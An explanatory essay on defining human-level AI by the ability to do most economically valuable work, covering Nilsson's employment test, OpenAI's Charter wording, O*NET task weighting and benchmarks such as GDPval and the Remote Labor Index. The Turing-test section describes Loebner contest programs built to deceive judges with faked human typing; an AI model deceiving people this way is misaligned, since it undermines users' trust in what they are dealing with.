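# Defining human-level AI by the ability to do most economically valuable work

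## What the definition says and where it came from

Human-level artificial intelligence means machines that match people's abilities in general, not only at one task such as chess. Many researchers call much the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Neither term provides a way to recognise such a machine. One widely used answer is a work-based definition, under which AI has reached human level when machines can do most, or all, of the work that people do for pay.

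Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and early leader of AI research, proposed a version of this definition, which he called the employment test, in the 2005 *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, gives another version, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could satisfy either version without satisfying the other.

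### Why researchers wanted to replace the Turing test

A work-based definition is an operational definition, which fixes the meaning of a word by a procedure that people can carry out. Shieber (2004), introducing a book on the Turing test, compares the idea with measuring length. You hold an object against one that everyone already accepts as a metre long, and if you can't tell the two lengths apart, the object is a metre long too. A test of intelligence can work the same way, with a person as the standard.

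In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He thought the question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* recounts. In the game, a man and a woman, hidden from a judge, each try to persuade the judge that they are the woman. Turing then had a machine take the man's place. Later versions mostly drop the question of sex and have the judge try to tell a human from a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't do so reliably.

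By the 1990s some researchers thought the Turing test was damaging their field. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), pointed out that the result depends on the judge. If a machine passes, either it is intelligent or the judge asked the wrong questions, and the rules provide no way to tell which. Judges' expectations also change over time. ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s, struck some people as quite human when it first appeared. At the Loebner competition, a Turing test contest with prize money, the slightest resemblance to ELIZA was enough for judges to identify a program. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs full of information.

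Hayes and Ford also disliked what a program has to do to win. One Loebner winner was programmed to mistype a word sometimes, then backspace and correct it at human typing speed. Speed and accuracy would reveal a machine, so a researcher who wants to pass the test ends up building a program that is good at deceiving people.

The game also can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless entry, because a player who seems convincing nine times out of ten will almost always lose. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, made the same complaint and added that a failed attempt gives researchers no indication of how to succeed.

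Whitby also thought it quite probable that nobody would ever build a machine that could pass the full test. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, which Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* summarises, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations. Five minutes is a short version of the test, but the result still illustrates the problem, because nobody could tell from it whether GPT-4.5 could do a paralegal's job.

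### Nilsson's employment test

In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) considered whether machines that reason, judge and perceive would put people out of work. In 2005, he used jobs to measure machines' abilities.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that follows emerging technologies, reproduces Nilsson's central passage. Nilsson reasoned that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans do, including holding a job. To pass his test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do. He measures progress as "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

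To show which jobs he meant, he printed a sample of 22 from America's Job Bank. In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) describes the Job Bank as a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The sample includes computer programmer, financial examiner, geographer, home health aide, security guard, marriage and family counsellor, dishwasher, roofer's helper and hand packer. A proofreader can do the whole job at a desk, but a dishwasher has to work with their hands, and a marriage counsellor has to understand how two people feel. Some of the jobs take years of training, while an average person could start others right away.

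If the list holds *N* jobs and machines can do *n* of them acceptably, progress is *n*/*N*. Machines that could do 11 of Nilsson's 22 jobs would score 50%, and each further job would add about four and a half percentage points. The employment test therefore gives partial credit, unlike the Turing test. Taken literally, it also means that geographers count as much as retail salespeople. The test answers Whitby's other complaint less well, because the jobs machines can't yet do show researchers where machines fall short, but not how to close the gap. Nilsson's separate proposal for closing it was to build general-purpose machines that people could teach.

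Nilsson also had to decide whether to count the jobs that machines could do or the jobs they had actually taken over. He chose the jobs they could do, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. When people stopped driving carriages, whip makers lost their jobs even though no machine had learned to do them, so counting lost jobs would overstate what AI can do. Luke Muehlhauser quotes the relevant lines from Nilsson in *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

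Work is automatable if a machine could do it, whether or not it has been automated. The employment test is meant to measure machines, so it concerns automatable work, which doesn't depend on wages, regulation or employers' habits. Employment statistics can't provide the score because they record what employers have done so far. Somebody has to give the machines the work and judge the results.

Nilsson expected colleagues, even those trying to build human-level AI, to protest that the test was far too difficult. Humans do every job on the list, so he answered by asking, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

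This is a good reply to anyone who uses "human-level" loosely, but it depends on taking "humans" to mean humanity as a whole, since no single person does all of those jobs. A machine could match any one person at everything that person can do and still score a few percent. The employment test therefore compares a machine with a whole workforce, which is a much higher standard than "human-level" first suggests.

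Nilsson's wording varied slightly. In the passage that sets up the test, he wrote of "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", without "most", but in the article's abstract he wrote that human-level AI would necessarily imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. In a later history of the field, Nilsson (2010) wrote that reaching human-level AI means "(at least)" knowing how to build things that can do what we now pay humans to do.

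The last two statements imply only that a machine at human level can do the jobs. A test also requires the converse, that a machine that can do the jobs is at human level. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel states this converse in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), where he describes Nilsson's view. On this "pragmatic approach", once an AI has made humans obsolete in most of the practical things they do, people should accept that it has human-level general intelligence. The list of jobs does not establish this extra premise.

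Some critics of the Turing test did not welcome a replacement. Whitby argued that an operational definition based on comparison with human beings was the last thing AI needed as a science. He wanted an account of intelligence that mentions neither humans nor machines, just as aerodynamics explains flight without mentioning birds. Hayes and Ford rejected human-level AI as a goal, observing that there is no shortage of humans and that we already know how to make more.

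Nilsson answered Hayes and Ford in his 2010 book by arguing that people will keep trying to automate human skills, partly because scientists want working models of the brain and partly because machines may cost less to employ than people. The economic reason seems right, since an employer choosing between a person and a cheaper machine doesn't care how many people there are. But it only supports a prediction about where researchers and money will go. It doesn't answer Whitby's objection, which was about what a science of intelligence needs.

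### From a proposal to a working definition

Researchers who wanted to revive the general ambitions of early AI found Nilsson's statement useful because it was rough. After a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, twelve of them tried to draw up a shared roadmap in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). AI systems at the time could each do one thing very well. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but adapting its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have taken substantial reprogramming, which the group likened to operating on a person's brain before every new kind of task.

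They wanted a target that would rule such systems out. They argued that human intelligence is so varied that a comprehensive and fine-grained measure of AGI is practically impossible, and that "a pragmatic, high-level goal is the best we can agree upon". They quoted Nilsson's abstract to state that goal.

Adams and colleagues took a common goal from Nilsson but left the measuring to other methods. Their milestones follow a child's mental development from birth to adulthood, rather than the jobs on his list. They described the goal as human performance across the full breadth of "cognitive and intellectual abilities", which is not obviously the same as being able to do Nilsson's jobs, which include roofer's helper and hand packer.

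Muehlhauser went further towards a test that someone could run, setting out four operational definitions of AGI in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty. The easiest was a strict Turing test, in which a program has to fool half the judges during a half-hour conversation that includes sound and pictures. The second was the coffee test, in which a robot has to walk into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. The third required a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and the hardest was the employment test.

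He suggested completing Nilsson's idea by fixing a standard list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and testing machines on them. His example was the American commercial driver's licence, which has a written part and a driving part. This is a good example because a machine that had only read the handbook would pass only the written part.

Muehlhauser conceded that this is a bit "unfair", because probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. But he argued that many unusually gifted people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each. A machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train much faster, provided it had the kind of general intelligence the exams are meant to detect. On this view, the long list tests the ability to learn. However, a machine with 1,500 skills already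 built in would also pass, so the results alone wouldn't show whether a machine could learn.

He treated the definition as provisional. In 1958 leading AI scientists had written that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort, but when machines beat the best players, AGI did not follow. Google's driverless car had likewise relied on what he called "cheats", such as precise maps its makers had prepared in advance. He wrote that Nilsson's version would "do for now" and that he expected to pick a new one within twenty years.

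### The Charter definition

OpenAI's definition appears in a statement of its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. How people interpret the definition therefore affects when the promise applies, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft later gave the term commercial consequences too.

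The wording has four parts, and each leaves something open.

OpenAI's definition requires the systems to be "highly autonomous", so software that lets one lawyer do the work of three is not AGI if the lawyer has to steer it. OpenAI gives no threshold for "highly", so a system that checks in with a manager once a day might or might not qualify. The definition refers to "systems" and Nilsson wrote of "machines", both plural, so neither wording requires one machine to do everything. A large enough collection of specialised programs and robots could in principle meet both.

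OpenAI's definition requires systems to "outperform humans", but it does not specify which humans, whether the average worker in an occupation or the best, or whether a machine must outperform them on quality, speed or price. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, uses tighter wording, describing machines that accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

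OpenAI's definition requires machines to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work, which presumably means more than half. That share could be measured by job titles, hours or wages, each of which would give a different result, and OpenAI doesn't specify which to use. Whichever measure is used, machines could be useless at 40% of the work and still count as AGI.

The systems must do "economically valuable work". The phrase does not exclude physical labour, so cleaning and construction count along with law and programming. It is less clear whether unpaid work counts. A parent's care for a child, for example, is unpaid but has economic value on some accounts. Nilsson's test in *AI Magazine* is narrower and covers only jobs that people are paid to do. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises that test for leaving out unpaid and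 unnoticed labour.

The Charter definition differs most sharply from Nilsson's test in requiring machines to outperform humans, where he required only acceptable work. If machines could do all 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample about as well as an ordinary employee, but none of them better, they would score 100% on his employment test and would not be AGI under the Charter definition. If they instead beat people at 12 of the jobs and could not do the other 10, they would score 55% on Nilsson's test but meet the Charter definition, provided that every job counts equally and the machines are autonomous enough.

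Employers expect people to do acceptable work. The typical paralegal meets that standard without outperforming paralegals in general. So OpenAI's wording describes something above human level at the work it covers, though people often use it to define human-level AI.

### The case for defining AI by work

Under any of these wordings, the definition has advantages over earlier ones. People can observe whether a machine meets it. They don't need a theory of thought or consciousness to check whether the machine has assembled an engine or prepared a set of accounts, and they can repeat the check later. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* reduces the question to whether an AI can "hold down a job".

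Work is also hard to fake. A program may charm a judge for five minutes, but a dishwashing robot has to get the plates clean. The tricks that won the Loebner competition don't help, because a machine doing a job has no reason to pass for a person. Goertzel draws the same contrast when he says that Nilsson cared whether a system could do the useful things people do, rather than whether it could fool anyone. Speed and accuracy count in the machine's favour, though it would have to hide them in Turing's game.

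The breadth of the job list guards against a repeat of the disappointment that followed computers' success at chess. A shortcut may work for one game or one road network, but it is unlikely to work for roofing, proofreading and helping grieving families as well. The list also covers several older challenges. For example, the Foresight Institute notes that making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is only a small part of a housekeeper's job.

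The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Foresight Institute quotes, describes a future in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to live on, and so receive almost all the income. Technologists find this future plausible, and economists, in his view, ignore it. Even someone certain that no machine will ever think would want to know how close that future is.

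## How economically valuable work is counted

Testing whether machines can do most economically valuable work requires a list of the work and a weight for each item. OpenAI's Charter provides neither, and Nilsson's test simply counts jobs. Researchers who compare AI with the labour market today usually take their list from O*NET, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors, and choose the weights themselves. The choice of weights alone can determine whether a given machine does most of the work or well under half of it.

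### How O*NET breaks occupations into tasks

The current release of O*NET has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 tasks, which are the separate pieces of work that make up an occupation. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, so if bookkeepers and paralegals both file documents, their filing appears as two tasks. A list of 2,087 work activities links similar tasks across occupations.

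O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists 12 tasks. Paralegals draft and edit contracts, wills and briefs, search statutes and court decisions, meet clients, file pleadings with the court clerk, call witnesses to testify, and keep the law library up to date. Some of this work needs only a computer, but other parts depend on people outside the office, such as a client who wants to discuss the case with a person.

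O*NET's sources include people who do the jobs, occupational experts, analysts and job postings. *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations and rates how important each task is, how relevant it is to the job, and how often workers do it. A "core" task scores at least 67% for relevance and at least 3 out of 5 for importance. These ratings do not include hours or pay. Frequency is a poor guide to how much of the job a task takes up, since a paralegal might check the court calendar for five minutes every morning but spend two whole days a month preparing exhibits.

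Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, combined the O*NET database with two surveys of workers and noted that O*NET covers only the United States and describes occupations, not individuals. A single entry therefore covers both a paralegal who runs a two-lawyer office and one who reviews contracts all day at a large firm. A machine might be able to do all of the contract reviewer's job but very little of the other paralegal's. In a country where most people farm small plots, the same machine would do a much smaller share of the work than in the United States.

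### The weighted share

With a list in hand, the measure that a work-based definition implies is a weighted share:

S = Σ w(i) × a(i)

Here a(i) is 1 if a machine can do task *i* and 0 if it can't, and w(i) is the weight of that task. The weights add up to 1, so S runs from 0 to 100%. Nilsson's fraction is the special case where the items are whole jobs with equal weights. A machine does "most" of the work if S is above 50%.

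Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and treat each job as a single task for now.

| Work | Workers | Pay per worker | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 20 | $100,000 | $2.00 million |
| Clerks | 30 | $45,000 | $1.35 million |
| Manual and care workers | 50 | $35,000 | $1.75 million |
| Total | 100 | | $5.10 million |

A machine that can do the analysts' and clerks' jobs covers 50 of the 100 workers, which is exactly half and so just short of "most". But those 50 people earn $3.35 million of the $5.1 million total wage bill, or 66%. A robot that could do only the manual and care jobs would also cover 50% of workers, but just 34% of the wage bill.

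Weighting jobs by pay seems to fit OpenAI's word "valuable" better than weighting them by headcount, since a wage is roughly what an employer will pay for the work. Headcount is a better guide to how many people a machine could replace. Weighting by pay counts one analyst nearly as much as three care workers, which some readers of the Charter would presumably not expect.

An occupation's total wages can easily be estimated by multiplying the number of workers by their typical pay. O*NET reports 366,200 paralegals in 2023 with median pay of $60,970, which comes to about $22 billion. Mean pay, which is usually somewhat higher, would be the right figure to use. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated total wages for 831 occupations in *GDPval*, a set of test tasks that OpenAI built from professional work. Where the data gave only hourly pay, they assumed a working year of 2,080 hours,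 but they acknowledged that this is wrong for actors, who rarely work forty hours a week all year.

### From whole jobs to tasks

Dividing an occupation's pay among its tasks is harder. If all 12 paralegal tasks were weighted equally, each would account for about $1.9 billion in pay, and keeping the law library current would count as much as drafting every contract and brief.

Patwardhan and colleagues instead divided each of O*NET's three ratings by its maximum and averaged the results. A task with the highest possible frequency, an importance of 3 out of 5 and a relevance of 90% scores (1 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.83. A task with a frequency of only 2 out of 7, but full marks for importance and relevance, scores 0.76. The two get nearly the same weight, even if the first takes up most of the week. The O*NET releases they used had no ratings for some occupations. One of these was software developers,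 where the weights matter a great deal for AI, and there they counted how often each task appeared on the list.

Other researchers divide jobs differently. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) weights tasks by working time, estimated from O\*NET's relevance and frequency ratings. It reports that an influential earlier study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by whether they were core or supplemental, and that two researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model, Claude, to estimate how long each task takes. None of these weights comes from timing people at work.

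Counting tasks also credits a machine for doing part of a job, which Nilsson would not have done. If a machine can do 11 of a paralegal's 12 tasks, it does 92% of the occupation by a simple count, but it can't do the job. A machine that could do all but one task in every occupation would have a very high S and would score zero on the employment test. How much this matters depends on the leftover task. A law firm can easily give the filing of pleadings to somebody else, but it may have to keep the paralegal to meet clients and find out what they need.

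Even a(i) involves a choice, because a machine can often do a task only with help. Mouchel and colleagues measure "exposure", which is a weaker standard than being able to do the work. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could at least halve the time it takes a worker, at equal quality, and 0 if AI could not. Tasks that AI could speed up this much only with additional software, deeper integration into a company's systems, or the ability to interpret images get partial credit, which the researchers write as δ and normally set at one half.

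Mouchel and colleagues then varied δ, the amount of partial credit, and recounted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. Using task ratings that Eloundou and colleagues had obtained from GPT-4 in 2023, they counted 5.5 million workers with no partial credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. The share of the workforce rose from about 4% to about 57% with no change in the ratings or the AI. They conclude that the right value of δ depends on what the index is for, and that more evidence about AI can't settle it.

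The worker count is less sensitive to δ under their own newer ratings, ranging from 8.6 million to 45 million in the version they fitted to data on how people use Claude. The two sets of ratings can also differ considerably for the same occupation, with paralegals scoring 0.53 on the 2023 ratings and 0.86 on the newer ones.

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) may contain the closest published figure to S for the whole American economy. It catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools, matches them to the skills that 923 occupations require, and weights the result by wages. It estimates that AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages. Using a government classification of skills that does not take pay into account, it also estimates that AI could perform about 16% of tasks. So weighting by pay, which raised the machine's share in the example, doesn't always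 do so. The figures describe the tools available in 2025 and count a skill as automatable if suitable tools exist, which is a looser standard than either Nilsson's or OpenAI's.

### Unpaid work

These totals leave out unpaid work. If the example included unpaid housework and care equal to 60 more full-time workers, valued at $35,000 each like the manual and care work already counted, the total would rise from $5.1 million to $7.2 million. The machine that does the analysts' and clerks' jobs would have the same abilities, but its share of the value would fall from 66% to 47%, so it would no longer do most of the work. Its share by headcount would fall from 50% to 31%. A robot that could do the manual work, the care and the housework would now cover 53% of the value.

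It is reasonable to assume 60 unpaid workers for every 100 paid ones. *Care Work and Care Jobs for the Future of Decent Work* (International Labour Organization, 2018) estimated that people in 64 countries spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care work, including cooking, cleaning and looking after children and sick relatives. That is equivalent to 2 billion people working eight hours a day. About 3.3 billion people worldwide were employed at the time, so even though the estimate covers only 64 countries, it amounts to the equivalent of about 60 full-time unpaid workers for every 100 people in employment.

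The value of the work is much less clear. The International Labour Organization priced the hours at the minimum wage and got about 9% of global GDP. *Household Satellite Account, UK: 2015 and 2016* (Office for National Statistics, 2018) valued the UK's unpaid household work in 2016 at £1.24 trillion, or 63% of GDP. *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (Bridgman, Dugan and colleagues, 2012) found that counting household production would have raised US GDP by 26% in 2010.

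British and American households probably differ much less than those last two figures suggest. The British statisticians estimated the cost of buying the childcare, meals, laundry and transport that households provide for themselves, while the American ones priced the hours at roughly what domestic workers earn. Since nobody pays for the work, statisticians have to choose a price, and the choice affects S directly. In the example, pricing housework at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour gives about $15,000 a year per worker and brings the machine back up to 56%. The machine falls below half once the price passes about $26,700 a year per worker.

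Unpaid work is easier to leave out because it has no wage to look up and no employer to decide whether the result is acceptable. But leaving it out gives it a weight of zero, so childcare enters the total when a parent hires a nanny, even though the child needs the same things as before. Household accounts avoid this by counting an activity as work if you could pay somebody else to do it, so cooking counts and eating doesn't. A work-based definition could use the same rule, and "economically valuable" would then cover much more than jobs.

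### Physical work

Dropping physical work has a larger effect in the other direction. Without the 50 manual and care workers, the example has only analysts and clerks left, and the machine that does both jobs covers 100% of the work instead of 66%. A much weaker machine that could do only the analysts' job would also count as doing most of the work. Analysts are 20% of all the workers and earn 39% of the full wage bill, but they earn 60% of the pay for desk work.

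Researchers can either keep physical work in the total and count it as work the machine can't do, or remove it from the total. Reports of results often don't make clear which they did. Mouchel and colleagues keep physical tasks and mostly score them at zero. Chopra and colleagues leave robots out of their estimate of what AI can do, but compare the result with a labour market of over $9.4 trillion, which includes builders and nurses. Both studies therefore give AI a lower score than they would if they removed physical work from the total.

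GDPval covers only occupations that are "predominantly digital". Patwardhan and colleagues picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then looked in each sector for the five such occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified every task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its tasks by weight. The researchers describe GDPval as a first version and plan to broaden it.

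The 60% rule brings in some occupations that few people would think of as computer work, such as supervisors of factory production workers. The sector rule also excludes some occupations that earn more in total than ones it includes. Concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, are among the 44 occupations because they rank fifth in real estate. Paralegals together earn about twelve times as much but are left out because they rank below lawyers, accountants and software developers in their sector.

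Other authors exclude physical work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes a post-AGI economy as one where AI can perform or coordinate a large share of "economically valuable cognitive work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades progress towards AGI without counting physical tasks. Adams and colleagues had also limited their goal to cognitive and intellectual abilities.

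Whether the narrowing changes the verdict in the real economy depends on how much pay goes to work done on a computer. Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a third of the total that Chopra and colleagues give. This share differs from the share for all computer work because it leaves out many digital occupations and includes pay for the parts of these jobs done away from a screen.

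Dingel and Neiman (2020) offer a better proxy for computer work in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* They used O*NET's surveys to rule out occupations such as those in which people work outdoors every day or spend their time operating vehicles or machinery. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs account for 46% of wages. Their method leaves out tasks such as a nurse's paperwork, so the true share of pay for computer work may be higher. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a machine that could do all these jobs would still fall short of "most" work, measured by jobs or by pay, but would score 100% if only these jobs counted.

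The Charter's wording covers physical labour, so a company that announced AGI after testing only desk work would be applying a different definition from the published one. The best argument for leaving physical work out is that the definition is supposed to identify intelligence, and a person who can't use their hands is no less intelligent for it. This is a reasonable point about intelligence, but a much weaker reading of the Charter.

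### The objection that choosing paid work is a value judgement

Some critics object to using economic value as the measure. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that "intelligent", like "healthy", expresses what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say that it is good in some way, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour is worth having. In their view, OpenAI's wording assumes that work with economic value matters more than other work. They group it with Nilsson's employment test and a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to test whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

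They make the same criticism of leaving out physical tasks, since ranking mental work above physical work is also a judgement about what matters. They say *Levels of AGI* doesn't explain the exclusion, and argue that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into a test. They seem right about setting the standard, because anyone can see whether a robot has made the bed. But running the test is harder, since a robot costs far more to build and try out than a program does.

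One reply is that every measure needs weights, and counting all jobs equally, as Nilsson did, is also a choice of weights. A critic who wants childcare to count for more has to say how much more, which is also a value judgement. Wages are at least public, so anyone can look up what care workers earn and how many there are, and redo the calculation. Wages also result from a very large number of separate bargains, so an AI company can't easily adjust them to suit its latest product.

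The first half of this reply doesn't really answer Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who agree that no definition can avoid values and say this isn't a flaw. They object to presenting value choices as technical ones. The point about public prices is stronger, but it applies only to work that has a price. For housework, somebody has to make one up, and the British and American accounts show how much discretion that involves.

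A public price can also be a bad guide to value. Ruan points out that the price of an abundant digital good may approach zero even if its benefit is immense, while a monopolised input can be expensive and leave people worse off. Pay has similar problems, because it partly reflects bargaining power and how many other people could do the job. Ruan would keep prices as "partial signals", which seems fair. They are useful for estimating how much income machines could take over, the question that interested Hanson. They say much less about how important the work is to the people who depend on it, and a care worker's low wage is a good example. (Prices also shift as machines take over work, which changes the weights.)

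Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) accept in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that careful definitions may help with these problems, but they would still prefer many specific goals to a single overarching one. For S, this would mean reporting separate figures for desk work, physical work and unpaid work without adding them up. Separate figures would be more informative than a single percentage, but OpenAI would still need a yes-or-no verdict, because its promise to stop competing depends on one.

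Mouchel and colleagues make a less drastic suggestion, that anyone who publishes an index for policy use should state the choices behind it and report the main results under the alternatives. For the machine in the example, that would mean publishing 66% for paid work, 47% with housework included and 100% for desk work alone. Readers could then see that the machine does most of the work only under some ways of counting, and ask why its developer preferred one of them.

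## How machines are tested on paid work, and the results

Calculating the weighted share S requires a list of work, a set of weights, and a(i), which is whether a machine can do each task. The example of the analysts and clerks used assumed values for a(i), but finding the real ones requires giving machines real work and judging their output. Several groups have done this since 2025, and their results differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83% on one test of professional work and 39% on another.

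### Single tasks

GDPval, the higher-scoring of those two tests, covers 44 mostly digital occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with at least four years of experience in these occupations, and 14 on average, to write tasks based on their actual work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and the finished product a professional made in response. Other professionals reviewed each task about five times before it entered the full set of 1,320. OpenAI's scores come from 220 of these, five for each occupation. Half of the 220 would take an expert five hours or less, and the longest would take 100 hours.

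To grade an answer, a professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more pieces of work without knowing who made them. Grading takes over an hour. Each model attempts every task three times and three people judge each attempt, giving nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

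When OpenAI released the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, scoring 47.6%. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored about 39%, and the older GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Claude produced better-looking documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Scores then rose quickly. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figures of 70.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, both from early 2026.

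The Charter definition requires machines to outperform people, so tying with experienced professionals isn't enough. A machine that matches or beats them in more than four comparisons out of five seems to be doing most of the work in the test, but it may not meet that definition. The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a small lead over the professionals would be weak evidence that the machine is better.

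By Nilsson's standard of acceptable work, on the other hand, the scores are too low. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated its work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and catastrophic about 3% of the time, which meant something like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. They preferred GPT-5's work 23% of the time, and the rest of the time, nearly half, they rated it usable but weaker than the human's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons and 71% of those losses were at least usable, then roughly 82% of its work was acceptable, more than twice its official score.

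A machine that does acceptable work most of the time still needs somebody to check it, and the GDPval paper estimates what this costs. Suppose a professional tries the model once and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The average time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time needed to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the task takes by hand. H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals and needed only four or five minutes. With w at 39%, though, the total comes to about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, checking the work and redoing the failures took longer than doing everything by hand. None of this includes the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

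Checking a system's work takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task. A system that needs this much checking is hard to describe as "highly autonomous", even if its work is often better than a person's.

JobBench, published in May 2026, also consists of separate desk tasks, but Li and colleagues chose them based on what workers want to hand over to AI. They started from Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each duty in their occupation. The researchers kept occupations that averaged above 3, ranked them by total wages, and built 130 tasks in 35 of them.

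Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against books, news files and public records. A GDPval task for the same occupation provides a packet of sources and requires one publishable article. The JobBench task is given to an AI agent, a system that can use tools such as a web browser and carry out many steps by itself. The agent has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, work out where pollution exceeded the limits, and put together the material for a story.

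The grading is stricter too. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, which the researchers group into chains called rubrics. An agent earns the weight of a rubric only by meeting every criterion in it, so its score on a task is

s = Σ w(r) × z(r) / Σ w(r)

where w(r) is the weight of rubric *r*, and z(r) is 1 if the agent meets all of its criteria and 0 if it misses any. An agent that met each criterion 90% of the time would complete a chain of five only 59% of the time, assuming its mistakes were independent. Another AI model does the judging, which makes JobBench far cheaper to run than GDPval.

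On the harder half of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easier half, where agents don't need to search the web and have fewer conflicts between sources to resolve. Li and colleagues kept a task only if their trial agents, between them, could satisfy more than 90% of its rubrics over several attempts. So at least one agent had managed nearly every part at least once, but none could do so consistently.

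The Charter definition doesn't consider which tasks workers want to hand over, though that is a sensible guide to what developers should build. Work that people enjoy and would hate to give up is still economically valuable. Li and colleagues themselves warn against using JobBench to decide whether AI can replace workers.

### Whole projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that called for a finished product, such as a working game or a set of architectural drawings. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold samples of past work along with the original brief and files. Half had taken the freelancer at least 11.5 hours, and the average was nearly 29. The median price was $200, though some cost over $10,000.

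For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, far more often than GDPval's graders, probably because so much of the agents' work was plainly unusable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

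When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Nearly half of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about a sixth had corrupted files. One failed video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly audio editing, images, written reports and simple interactive charts.

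The best score on the index rose from one project in forty to about two in five in thirteen months. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 in an update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. All three had better supporting software than the original agents. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

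That large improvement makes it much harder to argue that machines can do only fragments of jobs. But a freelancer whose clients rejected 59% of projects would soon go out of business. Someone would also have to check which of Fable 5.2's projects were fit to deliver, and that takes expertise for a video game or a building design.

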